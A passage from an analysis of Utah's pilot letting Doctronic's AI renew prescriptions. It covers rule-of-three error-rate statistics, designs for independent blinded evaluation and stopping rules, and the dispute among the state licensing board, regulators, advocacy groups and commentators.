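n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then becomes n × p ≈ 3, so:

upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. An AI with an error rate above the limit would have less than a 5% chance of producing a record with no errors.

| Renewals without a serious error | Upper limit on the error rate | Chance of a clean record if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 |
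|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 37% |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 11% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 5% |

After 250 renewals without a serious error, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%. An AI that makes a serious error in one renewal in 1,000 would pass a test of this size 78% of the time. Oskowitz told Fortune that tens of thousands of people could use the system in its first year. Over 20,000 renewals, a 1.2% rate would mean 240 serious errors, and a 0.1% rate would mean 20.

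Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 renewals without a serious error. With one serious error, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so about 4,700 renewals are needed. With two, about 6,300 are needed. The agreement's original plan called for reviewing every decision for only 1,250 patients across phases one and two. With one renewal each, even a record with no serious errors would have left a rate as high as 0.24% possible.

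The rule also assumes that the judges would recognise every serious error. If they recognise only half, the upper limit doubles. Finding no serious errors in 250 renewals is then consistent with a true rate of up to 2.4%, and lowering the limit to 0.1% takes 6,000 renewals with none found.

Testing each medication group separately is sensible, because an AI that is safe with vitamins may not be safe with blood thinners. After 250 clean renewals in each of nine groups, the upper limit on the error rate is 1.2% for each group. The 0.13% limit applies only to the average across all 2,250 renewals.

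Several small tests also give a poor system several chances to pass. An AI with a serious error rate of 1% has an 8% chance of handling 250 renewals without a serious error. If it has that rate in all nine groups, there is about a 53% chance that at least one group will have no serious errors. The office could still refuse to let that group advance, but it would need other evidence to detect the problem.

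### When to stop requiring approval

A sound test for leaving phase one would use judges who do not work for Doctronic. They would decide whether to renew each prescription without knowing the AI's answer, with renewals and escalations mixed in random order. For at least some patients, they would also have the full health record or speak to the patient, so they could discover what the AI failed to ask.

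The agreement also provides for a language model to review every conversation. This makes it practical to look for obvious problems in large numbers of cases, but the model may miss the same problems the AI does, so it can't replace independent judges.

The test should also weigh errors by how much harm they could do. Suppose a minor error counts as 1 point and a serious one as 100. One AI makes 30 minor errors in 1,000 renewals, and another makes 20 minor errors and 10 serious ones. Both are right 97% of the time, but the first scores 30 points and the second 1,020. Doctronic already rates the risk of disagreements, so the independent judges could apply the same kind of scale to every error they find, including those that the company's physicians missed.

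The organisers need to set the acceptable error rate before they see the results. According to the FAQ, an AI in these pilots ordinarily has to meet a numerical threshold for agreement with clinicians before it advances. But the Doctronic agreement lists measures, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, and gives no number for any of them. The office's director can also give written approval for changes to the company's proposal. The office used this flexibility to make phase one stricter, but it could also use it to relax the requirements after disappointing results.

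The agreement measures the share of requests that the AI approves but sets no target, so it is unclear whether a higher share would count as better. If it did, Doctronic would have a reason to escalate less. That would go against the office's intent, since companies should gain nothing by escalating less, according to the FAQ.

A reasonable limit on the AI's serious errors would depend on how often physicians make them in ordinary renewals. Nobody seems to have a good figure, and the office acknowledges in its memorandum that national data on how carefully physicians review renewals are limited. The independent judges could assess a sample of ordinary renewals alongside the AI's. A limit of one in 1,000 for the AI may be stricter than necessary if physicians make a serious error in one renewal in 200, but it would be far too lax if they make one in 10,000.

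In phase two, physicians would review every renewal after the AI has issued it. Pavelle told Fortune that a prescription is almost always waiting at the pharmacy within 30 minutes of the start of the conversation, so even a same-day review may come after the patient has taken the first pill. If a medicine causes harm gradually over weeks, a quick review could still prevent much of it. But the agreement sets no deadline for these reviews, and a review after a month would be much less useful.

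Sampling has to continue in phase three, because the software, the patients and medical guidelines will all change. If physicians review a random 10% of renewals, they will find the first serious error after an average of ten have occurred, or 20 if they review 5%. These averages don't depend on the number of renewals or how rare errors are, but they assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. Physicians would find the most harmful errors sooner if they reviewed a larger share of renewals for high-risk medicines.

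Finally, the organisers need a stopping rule that sends renewals back to a physician for approval if the AI gets worse. For example, they could restore approval whenever a block of 1,000 reviewed renewals contains four or more serious errors. About 2% of blocks would reach that threshold by chance if the true rate of serious errors is 1 in 1,000, and about 73% would if the rate rises to 5 in 1,000. A death or another very grave error should lead to an immediate pause regardless of the count. The office can already end the agreement at any time for any reason, but a rule set in advance would make it harder to delay action when a popular service runs into trouble.

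### The dispute over the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board, which advises the state on regulating physicians, learned of the pilot only after it had begun. In a letter of 20 April 2026 signed by 11 of its 14 members, the board called for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The signatories argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the medicine still works, and that patients who keep renewing without this review may spend months or years on outdated treatment.

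The Utah Department of Commerce replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). It declined to suspend the pilot because a licensed physician was reviewing every renewal, which in its view kept phase one at the standard of care. It added that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before phase two, and that the state's AI policy office could change or cancel the pilot if the AI missed its safety benchmarks.

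This is a fairly strong argument for continuing phase one. The memorandum of May 2026 strengthens it by comparing the pilot with ordinary practice. Physicians covering for a colleague often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and telehealth companies renew prescriptions for patients whose records they can't see. Utah also lets pharmacists dispense an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. If ordinary renewals are often this cursory, an AI that asks every patient about side effects might be an improvement.

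The memorandum also describes limits of this comparison. A pharmacist may know the patient, and an emergency doctor can examine them. A full health record also matters most in long-term treatment, because the right dose can change with a patient's kidney function or blood pressure. The office decided to encourage patients to share their records but not to require it. This was partly because an estimated 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a requirement might exclude those who need the service most.

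One of its reasons for not requiring records is weaker. The memorandum says the drug list excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet it also names a kidney test as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, and proposes that patients taking any of three blood thinners have current laboratory results on file. The office has since removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats.

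The first data partly support both sides. Physicians wanted more information about roughly a quarter of the requests, which fits the board's view that renewals are often more than a formality. They saw no such need for the rest, which fits the office's view that many are routine. The AI would be valuable if it could reliably tell which requests need attention, but according to the first physicians, it missed a quarter of those that did.

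The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) supported the call for a suspension in May. It warned that pressure to work quickly could lead physicians to rubber-stamp the AI's output, and asked regulators to require a record of when physicians reject it. Physicians questioned 9% of recommendations in phase one, so their review was not purely a formality. Planted cases or independent judges would still test the group's concern better than a record of rejections.

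In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents internal medicine specialists, wrote to the board that agreement rates alone do not establish that the AI is safe to use independently. It warned of automation bias but did not ask for the pilot to stop. It urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence of safety, including evidence on whether the AI misses clinically important problems or works less well for disadvantaged groups.

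The evidence best supports the view that the pilot can produce useful data while physicians approve every renewal, but that the data published so far cannot justify removing their approval. The office's independent evaluation could supply the missing evidence if its judges are blinded, have better information than the AI and review enough cases. If they only check that Doctronic added up its own physicians' decisions correctly, the main uncertainty will remain.

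Waiting for better evidence could itself harm patients. The memorandum cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and Medical Economics (2026) reports that new patients in major American cities wait about 26 days on average for an appointment. Faster renewals could prevent some of this harm. But the office wrote after three months that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, and nobody has shown how many of these deaths an AI renewal service could prevent. Phase one already offers patients much of the convenience, so the fair comparison is between AI renewals with and without a physician's approval. The main benefits of removing approval are a shorter wait and less work for physicians, and the pilot could measure both.

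Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, viewed the pilot more favourably in the commentary *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (March 2026). She considered it a promising way to improve access to medicines and its safeguards meaningful. But she criticised the limited evidence before launch, the lack of plans for independent evaluation or for publishing the company's findings, and terms of service in which Doctronic disclaimed liability. She also pointed out that physicians use the end of a prescription to see patients and check for other problems, so an AI could make every renewal decision correctly and still cause patients to miss a blood pressure check or a cancer screening.

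The state has since acted on several of these criticisms. It has published the first data, started the independent evaluation and included Mello in its advisory group on healthcare AI. It now tells patients in the FAQ that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. The agreement also limits how many renewals a patient can receive before seeing a clinician, which reduces but does not remove the risk of losing contact.

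Mello has also warned of "scope creep", in which approval for one narrow use of AI leads quickly to much wider use. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports that Utah had already allowed a second company, Legion Health, to renew some psychiatric medicines. In October 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medicines without human review. According to the FAQ, Nolla Health, one of the companies now in the programme, may use AI to diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams. A mistake with acne would probably do less harm than a wrongly renewed blood thinner, but the AI would be choosing a new treatment instead of continuing one a physician had already prescribed.
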